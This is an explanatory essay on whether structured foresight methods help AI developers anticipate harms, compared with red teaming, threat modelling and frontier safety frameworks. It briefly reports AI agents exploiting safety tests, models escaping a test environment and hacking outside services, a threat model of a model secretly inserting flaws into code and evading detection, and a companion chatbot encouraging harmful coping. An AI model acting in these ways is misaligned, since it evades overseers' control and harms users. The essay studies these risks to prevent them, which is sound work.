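# Can structured foresight methods help developers anticipate harms from frontier AI systems?

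## What structured foresight is and how its success can be judged

Structured foresight is a family of procedures for working out what may follow from a decision, an event or a technology. Unlike unaided guessing, it takes a group through set steps, first to generate possible consequences and then to examine them. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for policy teams from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), distinguishes foresight from forecasting. Forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system works in a fixed way, so they become less reliable as the system changes. Foresight allows for that change from the start and considers several futures.

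Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, already have two other ways to look for potential harms. In red teaming, testers try to make an existing system behave harmfully. In threat modelling, analysts work out step by step how a particular actor or fault could lead to a particular loss, and where someone could stop it. Whether foresight adds anything to these depends on how each method works and what counts as success.

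### From technology assessment to anticipatory governance

In the 1960s a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, led by Emilio Daddario, held hearings on how Congress could learn about the side effects of new technologies early enough to act. Technology assessment, which grew out of this period, is the study of a technology's likely social, economic, legal and environmental effects, usually for a public body. Early subjects included supersonic aircraft, pollution and genetic screening. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and several European parliaments later set up similar bodies.

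Classical technology assessment was a report by experts for legislators. Later versions changed who took part and when. Participatory assessment brought in lay people and interest groups, for example through consensus conferences and scenario workshops. Constructive assessment, which began in the Netherlands, gave designers the findings while they could still change the product. This was partly a response to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to see early on, when it is easy to change, and that it has become hard to change by the time they are clear. Anticipatory governance, a term that spread in the 2000s, goes further and makes foresight a standing part of government, linked to policy decisions and with regular feedback on how earlier decisions turned out.

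A foresight exercise that an AI company runs on its own product is closest to the constructive version, because the people assessing the technology work alongside the people who can change it. Unlike a parliamentary office, these assessors also have a commercial stake in the answer.

### How the methods run

**Futures wheel.** Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971, as a student at what is now Antioch University New England. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) describes a procedure that needs only paper, a pen and a group. The leader writes a trend in the middle of the page and asks what follows from it, and the answers form the first ring. The leader then tells the group to forget the trend and give the most likely consequences of each item in the first ring. These form a second ring, and so on. In Glenn's example, the trend is that communications devices keep getting smaller and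 cheaper. The first ring includes a faster and more complex daily life, and the second includes information overload.

Groups can fill the wheel quickly and prune it afterwards, or they can apply a "rule of unanimity", under which an item goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. The strict rule keeps out wild speculation, but probably also some warnings that only one person in the room is placed to see. In a looser version, set out in a European Commission worksheet, participants spend five to ten minutes adding one or two second-order impacts to each first-order impact they have selected, then twenty minutes making sure that everyone understands them. Glenn acknowledges that a wheel is no better than the judgement of the people who draw it, that they may mistake a correlation for a cause, and that the rings don't clearly show how soon or how likely each impact is.

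A **scenario set** is a group of internally consistent accounts of the future that planners use to check a plan. They begin by listing the forces that could shape the outcome. The Dutch public health institute RIVM ranks these forces by importance and uncertainty, then chooses contrasting "logics" to organise the stories. The simplest way to do this is with a two-by-two matrix, in which two important and uncertain forces become the axes and the four corners become four futures. GO-Science's *Scenarios*, a worksheet for workshop leaders, allots 45 to 60 minutes to the axes. Participants then describe the world in each corner, name it, work out what it would mean for them and draw recommendations. For a companion chatbot, the axes might be how strictly the law limits such products for minors and whether people use them for idle chat or as a main confidant, and a safety measure that works in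 only one of the four corners would be fragile.

**Delphi panel.** A Delphi panel collects expert opinion through repeated anonymous questionnaires. In the version that GO-Science recommends, the organisers do the following:

1. They settle on an open question and recruit 12 to 16 experts from different fields.
2. They ask each expert for about ten relevant issues, then merge the answers into one list.
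3. They send the list back, and each expert picks the ten most important issues.
4. They return roughly the top 40 per cent for scoring by importance and, if useful, by urgency.
5. They average the scores and write up the disagreements along with the ranking.

This takes three to six months. Panels can be much bigger. The UK's Food Standards Agency, for example, invited 300 people to one on the food system. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave ratings with reasons, read what their peers had written and could then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of status, but it doesn't help if the panel's members all think alike.

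**Premortem.** The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem for project teams. The leader describes the plan, then asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out, and the team then changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Treating the failure as a fact makes it easier to speak up, because people can explain why the plan failed without seeming disloyal for doubting it.

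In a **tabletop exercise**, participants play roles, often their own jobs, and respond to an unfolding event. A facilitator describes the opening situation, asks each person what they would do, and releases further news at intervals. At a chatbot company, the exercise might open with a journalist's call about a teenager's death. An hour of game time later, the safety team finds three similar conversations in the logs, and then a regulator asks for all of them. Participants do not touch the live system. Afterwards, the group discusses where information was missing and who lacked the authority to act. Because the organiser chooses the harm in advance, a tabletop exercise is a weak way to discover new harms, but it is much better at showing whether an organisation could cope with one.

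### Where each approach starts

Foresight starts with a technology in ordinary use and extends to the people and institutions around it. It can therefore identify harms that arise when the system works as its makers intended.

Threat modelling starts from an adversary or a loss and works out how the harm could come about. Security engineers often start with an attacker, while safety engineers have a method called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which starts with losses that the people concerned consider unacceptable. As *E-LENS* (2025) describes it, analysts distinguish loss states, hazard states (no loss yet, but one could follow) and safe states, then look for ways the system could move from a safe state to a hazard state. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the steps from the method's handbook: analysts define the losses,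 model who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and write "loss scenarios" that explain how those actions could come about.

In red teaming, testers give the system inputs, read its outputs and record the failures. This has a major advantage over a futures wheel, because the failures are facts about the system rather than conjectures. However, red teaming can't begin until there is a system to test.

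In practice the boundaries are loose, because red teamers usually start with some idea of which harms to look for. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) argue in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that even automated red teaming relies on predefined threat models. One brief quoted in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) told testers to draw out stereotypes about *jibangdae*, a Korean term for universities outside the capital, so someone had chosen the harm before testing began.

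Threat modelling can also come close to foresight, because STPA lets analysts decide what counts as a loss. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) adapts STPA to self-driving cars by starting from psychological losses. A premortem usually counts as a foresight method, but it starts from a failure, as a threat model does. Glenn recommends using a futures wheel's output as input to other techniques, so a team could reasonably draw a wheel, build threat models for the worst items on it and then red-team the system for those items.

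### One companion chatbot, three approaches

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave workshop teams an imaginary product called Salieri, a talking chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support. Salieri is a good test case because it is easy to picture and its harms range from one bad reply to a gradual change in how people live.

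Govers and colleagues adapted the futures wheel, a foresight method, by placing at its centre the statement that chatbot companions will become mainstream. In the first ring of an illustrative wheel, lonely people might talk to the companion every day. In the second, they call their friends less, and teenagers get less practice at quarrelling and making up. In the third, the company retires an old model and many people lose their closest confidant at once. All of this could happen even if none of the chatbot's replies were faulty. Zhou and colleagues had language models play different stakeholders to generate risks for a companion chatbot. They list a similar harm, over-reliance that gets in the way of real social relationships.

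*Threat modelling.* Suppose the loss is a user's suicide. The hazard is that a user in crisis is talking to the companion chatbot with no route to human help. One control action is for the chatbot to show a crisis line and urge the user to call it. STPA defines four ways a control action can be unsafe, and all four apply here.

| How the action goes wrong | With the crisis-line message |
|---|---|
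| It does not happen | The user hints at a plan and the chatbot carries on chatting |
| It happens and creates a hazard | The message appears after a dark joke, and the user learns to hide such thoughts |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The message appears only after a long exchange about methods |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The chatbot shows the number once, then returns to role play |

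The analyst then asks how each could come about. For example, a filter that reads one message at a time would miss a crisis that the user reveals little by little over three weeks, which identifies the filter as a specific place to intervene. An analyst who starts from an adversary finds different harms, such as fraud by someone who runs a companion persona, wins a user's affection and asks for money.

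*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) red-teamed Replika, a companion app, using simulated vulnerable users. When one persona disclosed drinking every night to manage flashbacks, Replika replied, "I'll support you and help you keep this going." The rate of harmful replies was 6.2 per cent in conversations about self-harm as a way of coping and 12.5 per cent in those about entitlement. Scenarios written for a persona with generalised anxiety disorder produced no harmful replies.

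Other teams have built repeatable tests that are more standardised than a free-form attack but also start from the system's behaviour. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated suicide crises through the public interfaces of deployed companions, without the vendors' help. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used teenage mental-health cases written by clinicians, and kept the details of each case constant while varying how much the teenager disclosed, whether they accepted an offer of help or how they reacted to a refusal. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scores chatbots from 1 to 10 on measures that include enabling self-harm, sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) and reinforcing distorted beliefs.

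The missed crisis comes up under all three approaches because it is acute, has an obvious victim and is visible in a transcript. Fraud comes up most naturally when thinking about an adversary. Social withdrawal comes mainly from the wheel, though red teaming can find signs of it. Researchers who tested Replika judged that some of its reassuring replies risked deepening isolation and dependency. A tester can flag such a reply in a transcript, but finding out whether a million of them leave people lonelier requires studying users over months or years.

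### Four yardsticks

Asking whether foresight "worked" can mean asking whether someone foresaw the harm, whether they foresaw it because of the method, or whether anyone acted on the warning. These questions are easy to confuse, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

A method's *hit rate* is the share of actual harms that it listed beforehand. Suppose a chatbot team lists 40 harms before release. Three years later the public record contains ten distinct harms, and seven of them were on the list. The hit rate is 70 per cent. On its own, this number is easy to inflate by listing more harms. A list of 400 would probably have included all ten, but it would have been too long for any developer to do much with.

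So the hit rate should be read together with *false alarms*, predicted harms that did not occur even though nobody prevented them. Of the 40 items, 33 have not come true. Some still may, so a prediction needs a deadline before anyone can score it. One would expect most false alarms in the outer rings of a wheel, and the expert raters in Govers and colleagues' study did find chatbot risks less plausible the further out they sat, with ratings falling from 3.69 out of 5 in the first ring to 3.32 in the third. False alarms aren't always a serious fault. If checking a prediction takes an afternoon and the harm is a death, a developer should accept many of them.

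*Lead time* is the time available to act between a warning and the harm. A company warned two years before release can still drop a feature or change how it trains the model, but with two weeks left it can do little more than add a notice. When harm builds slowly, a warning that comes after release may still arrive before most of the damage.

The last yardstick is *usefulness to a decision*. Govers and colleagues told their teams that "mental health" is too vague a risk for a developer to work on, whereas a sycophantic relationship with the companion is specific enough to suggest remedies, such as adding friction to the conversation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for judging AI scenarios by how well they prepare people for a range of futures. It also asks for concrete triggers, so that plans that assumed slow progress are revised if, for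 example, AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. On this view, a scenario can be useful without coming true. That seems right, but it also makes usefulness easier to claim than the other yardsticks, and harder to check. GO-Science concedes that such work often has its impact by helping people avoid bad ideas, and that this link is hard to prove afterwards.

### Why the scores mislead

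A harm that is predicted and then prevented looks the same as a false alarm. In the earlier example of the team with 40 predictions, suppose the developer had acted on the list and prevented four of the seven harms it correctly predicted. Six harms would then occur instead of ten, and three of them would be on the list. The measured hit rate would fall from 70 to 50 per cent, and the number of predictions that did not come true would rise from 33 to 37. The method would score worse even though it had produced the same predictions and done much more good.

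By definition the four prevented harms are not false alarms, but telling them apart from false alarms requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention. Forecasters can partly address this by making their predictions conditional from the outset. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate each risk twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10 per cent. Readers can at least see from these estimates how much difference the experts expected mitigation to make. But only one of the two scenarios can happen, so the estimate for the other can't be checked directly. The next best evidence is what happened at a comparable company that ignored the warning, or a record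 of near misses. Without such evidence, anyone whose prediction failed could claim to have prevented the harm.

Vague predictions, by contrast, look better than they are. Glenn reproduces a wheel made for the US National Security Agency that has "more control" in one place and "less control" in another. He suggests that such contradictions may be a strength, because they show managers that the same event could lead to either outcome depending on how they respond. That is a fair point about planning, but contradictory predictions can't be scored meaningfully, because one of them will look right whatever happens.

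Predictions are easier to judge when they include thresholds and deadlines. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. But their scale also covers intangible harms that can't be counted, such as damage to democratic norms, and they acknowledge that two experts rating the same risk may have had different chains of events in mind.

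Hindsight also inflates hits. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know did, even when he asked them to set the knowledge aside. A reader who goes back to an old report after a scandal has the same difficulty. They notice the sentence that fits and can easily skip the many that don't, so they take a loose phrase like "harm to vulnerable users" as a prediction of the specific thing that happened.

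A forecast's measured success depends heavily on what the scorer accepts as a match. When Zhou and colleagues compared two lists of chatbot risks, they had software propose the five closest candidates for each item, checked the pairs by hand and allowed one item to match several others. A stricter rule would have produced a lower figure from the same lists. Scoring is fairest when the dated list and the matching rule are fixed before the outcomes are known, and when people who had no part in the predictions do the matching.

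Even when a team correctly anticipates a harm, the method may not be the reason. Over-reliance on a companion chatbot earned the top novelty rating in Zhou and colleagues' study, but they note that earlier research on technology and loneliness had already described this harm, so a team could have found it by reading that research. Showing that the wheel, or any other procedure, helped requires a comparison group that has the same information and time but works without it.

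## The case that foresight reaches harms that testing cannot

Advocates of foresight mostly base their case on where harms arise, rather than on controlled comparisons. Some harms come from how people and institutions respond to a system, so nobody can find them by examining the system alone. Others would show up in a test, but only if someone had thought to run it. Many advocates add that a foresight exercise can be worth doing even if its predictions turn out wrong, because it leaves an organisation better prepared.

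### Harms that arise outside the system

*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) describes a hypothetical pilot in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot app to veterans waiting to see a mental-health counsellor. One risk it identifies is that the department cites high usage figures to justify cutting in-person services. Veterans who needed a counsellor would then be worse off, even if every reply from the chatbot were kind and accurate.

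A red team reading transcripts would have no reason to flag anything, since the harmful act is a budget decision. Someone who knows how the department sets its budgets might well anticipate that decision. This is why Katzman and colleagues treat the choice of participants as a major part of planning the exercise. The policy institute Chatham House likewise recommends including non-technical perspectives, which can reveal side effects that a technical analysis would miss. Some of the remedies also lie outside the model. The department could track whether the app adds to other care or replaces it, and promise in advance not to treat usage as a reason for cuts. A developer can't impose either measure, but it could ask for both in the contract.

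In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar defends predictions about society, though he accepts much of the criticism that has given them a poor reputation. He proposes that analysts predict specific harms rather than the overall effect of AI agents. An analyst would take a plausible extension of today's agents, assume that laws, firms and habits stay roughly the same, and ask which features of the agent would make particular harms more likely. Developers can then change those features. They may have to do so early, because a routine update can put a new model into software used by billions of people.

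This caution limits how far ahead the analysis can extend. In the veterans' example, the app changes the institution around it, so assuming that the institution stays fixed is reasonable for the first step of the scenario but less so for each later step.

### A test needs a harm to look for

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the list of possible harms from frontier AI is incomplete, and so are the prompts and test environments that red teams build from it. In many other fields the possible harms are familiar. The paper gives the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and laboratories can detect it, so the open question is how often the drug causes it.

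Algorithmic bias shows how a worry can lead to a test. Software that ranks job applicants can look accurate on average while making far more mistakes about one group, and a tester will see this only after deciding to compare groups. According to Lazar, the harm was smaller than many people had feared because researchers raised the problem early and proposed fixes. That is hard to verify, as is any claim that a harm was prevented.

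Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A safety test based only on past incidents would inherently have this flaw.

Open-ended tests can reveal new kinds of behaviour, so the argument goes too far if it means that testers find only what they have already imagined. Blanchette and Vaast (2026), in *Cyber attacks?*, call for more anticipatory thinking after AI agents exploited safety tests in ways that nobody had anticipated, but those exploits came to light during testing. Open-ended tests are less help with slow, society-wide harms, or with a system that conceals what it can do.

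### Preparing instead of predicting

Some advocates of foresight give up accurate prediction as the main goal. David Guston's *Understanding ‘anticipatory governance’* (2013) defines anticipatory governance as a "broad-based capacity extended through society" for managing new technologies while that is still possible. Besides foresight, it requires engagement, which brings the public into the discussion, and integration, which brings social questions into research while scientists are still making their choices. Guston concedes that this approach may not be a complete solution.

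*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) reaches a similar position, based partly on the authors' work with a British geoengineering project. Its framework combines anticipation with reflexivity (researchers question their own assumptions), inclusion (outsiders take part) and responsiveness (the project can change course). On this view, a futures wheel is only one input. Predicting a harm helps a company only if it can change course. If it has already agreed who may suspend a feature, and on what evidence, it might cope even with a harm it didn't predict.

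Advocates also distrust forecasts that have done well so far. The OECD quotes the scenario planner Pierre Wack, who thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. He thought people come to rely on forecasts, which then fail to predict major shifts, when people need them most.

Katzman and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an anticipatory process by how the team ran it, what it documented and whether it acted on what it learned, not by whether its predictions came true. This is fair to a team whose warning prevented the harm. But a team can also score well by keeping excellent records of an exercise that found nothing, so these criteria can't replace checking how often predictions come true.

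Scenarios can also show whether a plan is coherent. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a race to build superhuman AI, argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone is acting against their own incentives without good reason. This can expose an empty slogan, a bad historical analogy or a policy that misses the main problem.

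The group says that while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. It revised the story to include an earlier crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its actual policy priorities too. A developer that has promised to withdraw a dangerous model could do the same by writing out the week of the withdrawal, including what happens to the hospitals that depend on the model and what its competitors do.

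The AI Futures Project treats failure to write such a story as a warning sign, but doesn't think success proves that a policy is good. It also admits that writing a scenario can create false confidence, and that vivid detail can make an event seem more likely than it is. Because the exercise starts from a plan, it reveals new harms only as a by-product.

### A model of what the record leaves out

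Carpenter and colleagues use "dark speculation" to mean writing detailed catastrophe scenarios and then having specialists estimate their likelihood and cost. Their paper expresses the argument about incomplete lists mathematically. It divides catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. An event can move from unimagined to imagined to observed, but never back. Without deliberate effort, people may learn about an unimagined event only when it happens, and writing scenarios is a way to learn about it sooner.

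To work out what this is worth, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. The total loss up to time *t* is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ, where n = N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. If the average loss is ξ (xi), the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Total risk is the sum of the losses from observed, imagined and unimagined kinds of event, but an analyst who relies on the historical record counts only the observed kinds.

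Such an analyst may still think of some other dangers by chance, with probability π for a given kind of event. On average, the analyst's estimate then differs from the scenario-based estimate by (π − 1) × λ × ξ. This difference is negative because π is less than 1, so the analyst underestimates the loss.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an insurer has recorded 20 large AI-assisted frauds in ten years, with an average loss of $5 million. A scenario writer then describes a new kind of event, in which a faulty update makes thousands of AI agents send wrong payments at once. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate that this would happen once in 50 years and cause $2 billion in losses.

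| Kind of event | Events a year (λ) | Average loss (ξ) | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (observed) | 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Faulty update (newly imagined) | 0.02 | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Total | | | $50 million |

Adding one class of event raises the expected loss from $10 million to $50 million a year. An analyst with a one in four chance of thinking of the faulty update would estimate $20 million on average. If the underwriters are right, that is $30 million too low, since (0.25 − 1) × 0.02 × $2 billion = −$30 million. The insurer's records would not have shown this risk, because an event this rare has an 82 per cent chance of not happening in a given decade.

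The analyst also underestimates how much losses can vary from year to year. If every fraud costs $5 million and every faulty update costs $2 billion, including faulty updates raises the standard deviation of annual losses from about $7 million to about $283 million. A single faulty update could bankrupt an insurer that set its reserves using the smaller figure.

The model covers less than the advocates' full case. The full version includes slow, continuous changes in risk, but Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave these out of the speculation process and concentrate on sudden catastrophes. A gradual loss of in-person care for veterans would therefore fall outside the calculation. They also treat catastrophes as independent, though they acknowledge that real ones can cluster or trigger each other. They find that the advantage of speculation is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks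 if other analysts get better at noticing dangers themselves.

### Why different people should write and price the scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency, which could be a company, a non-profit or a government body, write a detailed scenario. A separate community of underwriters would estimate the scenario's probability and cost. The agency would then combine these figures with estimates from real events, publish the result and start again with a new scenario.

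Each scenario sets out who acts, what they do and how one step leads to the next. In one example, a terrorist makes a toxic agent with help from an AI model, then uses it to attack the New York subway. Ideally, the scenario also includes a point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In this example, that point is the terrorist's request to the model, because a monitoring system could detect it and alert the security agencies.

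The writers' job is to imagine disturbing possibilities, and after weeks on a story they are poorly placed to judge that it is almost impossible. Carpenter and colleagues worry about "hyperanxiety", meaning inflated estimates that push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. Sceptical underwriters can correct for this. If the writers make the loss in a story ten times bigger and the underwriters respond by rating the event more than ten times less likely, the expected loss falls.

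This works only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers. If they share the writers' fears, the process can produce an unjustified alarm, especially in the early rounds, when one frightening scenario has a large effect on the average. Public debate often has no underwriters. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that for thirty years American discussion of cybersecurity has followed a pattern in which news media treat a scenario as evidence of the threat it describes.

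### The terrorism-insurance precedent

The US government already runs a similar exercise. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had too little history to price terrorism in the usual way. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers and commits the government to sharing very large losses. Since 2017, the Treasury has used its annual "data call" to ask insurers what an imaginary attack would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta. The Treasury specified the day and time, the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims.

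The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the results of the two latest rounds. Insured losses are about $1.5 billion for a 2025 scenario set in Newark and $14.6 billion for a 2026 scenario set in Ashburn, Virginia. In the Ashburn scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. Property damage and workers' compensation account for only about $1.6 billion, and nearly all the rest is cyber losses. An estimate limited to the explosion would have missed almost nine-tenths of the cost, which supports the advocates' point about tracing wider consequences.

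In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that the government should set up an equivalent for AI. They point out that existing AI war games don't produce systematic estimates of total damage. The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Because the law requires larger insurers to take part, at least 90 per cent of the relevant companies respond. More than 700 probably took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in the 2023 scenario exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

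The precedent supports only part of the proposal, however. In its scenarios, the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so their answers are no evidence that insurers can estimate λ. The Federal Insurance Office simulates the frequency of cyberattacks with a commercial tool, but in a separate analysis. The office has also left liability claims out of every scenario except the one in 2020 because they are hard to project. For an AI developer, claims from people harmed by its model could be the largest cost. No such attack on Atlanta has happened, so nobody can check how accurate the insurers' answers were.

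### Are the probabilities arbitrary?

Terrorism risk models have faced the same objection. Lyon, in *Modelling the unthinkable*, reports that when the modelling company AIR Worldwide put Washington, DC in its top tier for terrorism risk, the city's chief insurance regulator, Lawrence Mirel, complained that such models are inherently unreliable because they try to quantify human behaviour with too little data. AI insurers have the same difficulty. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that data on the frequency and size of losses are missing.

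The faulty update adds $200 million to the expected annual loss if the underwriters expect it once in ten years, but only $4 million if they expect it once in 500 years. A decade without such an event would be unsurprising either way, so the record can't show which estimate is right.

Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these errors average out to zero, so they make the total less precise without biasing it. But underwriters who have all read the same vivid story may well err in the same direction, and asking more underwriters would not correct the shared error.

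One reasonable reply is that leaving an event out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which is hard to defend when someone can explain how it would happen. In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues add that the exercise would be valuable even with noisy estimates, because it makes people think about countermeasures. They also note that terrorism insurance looked hopeless in autumn 2001, and that a thriving industry now covers every region of the United States. But in 2025 the government would have paid 80 per cent of an insurer's losses above its deductible after a big enough attack, so the industry's survival is weak evidence that insurers have the probabilities right.

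The objection therefore weakens the totals more than the stories. A developer would be unwise to base a release decision on the $50 million figure, but it could still use the story as a reason to limit how much money an agent can send without human approval. That precaution takes little effort and makes sense at any of these frequencies.

### Do the writers find real events?

The model's mathematics is a more serious problem. Each new scenario moves one event, which was possible all along, from the unimagined group to the imagined group, but real writers can also invent things that could never happen. The bias formula also compares the unspeculative analyst's estimate with the scenario-based estimate, not with the truth, so the analyst's "underestimate" follows largely from how Carpenter and colleagues set up the comparison.

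Suppose that banks would block the wrong payments, so the faulty update could never cause a large loss. The analyst who ignored it is then right, and the estimate that includes it is $40 million too high. The problem grows with the number of scenarios. If writers produce ten, underwriters price each at $40 million a year, and only three describe real dangers, the true total is $120 million. The scenario-based estimate of $400 million is $280 million too high, while the estimate of an analyst who ignored all ten is $120 million too low. With equal prices, including every scenario is more accurate than ignoring them all only if more than half are real. Underwriters could fix this by pricing the impossible ones at close to zero, but they would have to recognise them without any loss data.

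Bad scenarios also use up attention. Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that stories of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic events, or events similar to those they already know, and that some blind spots will remain. They also consider that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions that humans have not imagined, in which case some scenarios would have to stay secret. But they maintain that biased speculation is better than none, provided it generates new scenarios. This is true if the new scenarios could really happen. How often they could is an empirical question, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest trying dark speculation as the best way to find out whether it is useless.

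## The case that testing and threat modelling are enough

The main reason to favour testing over speculation is that a red team finds failures that have already happened, in a system the company can still change, while an imagined catastrophe may turn out to be impossible. People who hold this view can still think foresight has some value. They need only believe that skilled staff are scarce, and that another week of testing the model will reveal more real problems than a week spent on futures wheels.

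### What a working system can show

Anyone with access to the system can repeat a test. If a companion chatbot handles 12 of 200 simulated crises badly, its developer can retrain it, run the same 200 conversations and see whether the number falls. The chatbot's replies vary, so the developer should run each conversation several times. Two groups that draw a futures wheel for the same chatbot may well produce different wheels, and there is no comparable way to tell which is better.

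Ordinary computer security shows the value of repeatable testing. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that mature, shared tools give an advantage to defenders, who can find flaws efficiently and patch them before release, even though attackers can use the same tools. AI red teams have less of this advantage so far because their tools are mostly research code, often without regular maintenance.

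A test result also comes with the input that produced it, so engineers know where to start and can use that input to check the repair. Some faults have no known repair. For example, researchers have studied for over a decade how altered images mislead image classifiers, but have made little progress in preventing it. Even so, a developer that learns of such a fault before release can add other safeguards, limit access or hold the product back.

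In open-ended red teaming, testers explore a system without a fixed list of harms, so they can find unexpected hazards. A working model may do something that nobody in a meeting would have thought of, as did the AI agents that Blanchette and Vaast discuss. But testing also carries risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

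### From risk domain to test

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which catastrophic risks it will assess and what it will do about the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance. The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with Californian and European law:

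1. OpenAI chooses the risk domains. There are currently four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The harms must be severe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.
2. It develops threat models and scenarios of how a model could contribute to such harm.
3. It describes tiers of capability that would raise the risk. In the second of three tiers for loss of control, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection.
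4. It runs tests that approximate these capabilities, having decided in advance what score would be a warning. It also considers slower evidence, such as red teaming by experts and evaluations by outsiders.

One possible threat model is that an AI system hides flaws in the software it writes for its developer. One of OpenAI's examples of a second-tier ability is inserting subtle flaws that survive expert review. A test for this could have the model write a set of programs, tell it to include a flaw in some of them, and count how many flaws the reviewers miss.

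OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links thresholds to decisions. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

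OpenAI acted on these rules in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company judged that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. *Path to Astra* explains that by September 1 the company had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, though the Hugging Face incident contributed to that decision. This is good evidence that a test can change what a developer does when the threshold already exists. But OpenAI also concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework.

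OpenAI uses some of its tests mainly to rule out a capability, because a high score doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold. It also treats the capability found in a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools or techniques may reveal more. These positions are in some tension, because a low score rules out much less if the model could have done better. OpenAI therefore adds a safety margin, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

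Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar thresholds but ties them less closely to particular tests. One threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months with its threat models, its evidence and the risk remaining after safeguards. That flexibility is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but it weakens the claim that testing offers fixed standards. Anthropic also concedes that one organisation's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

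### What a complete risk scenario contains

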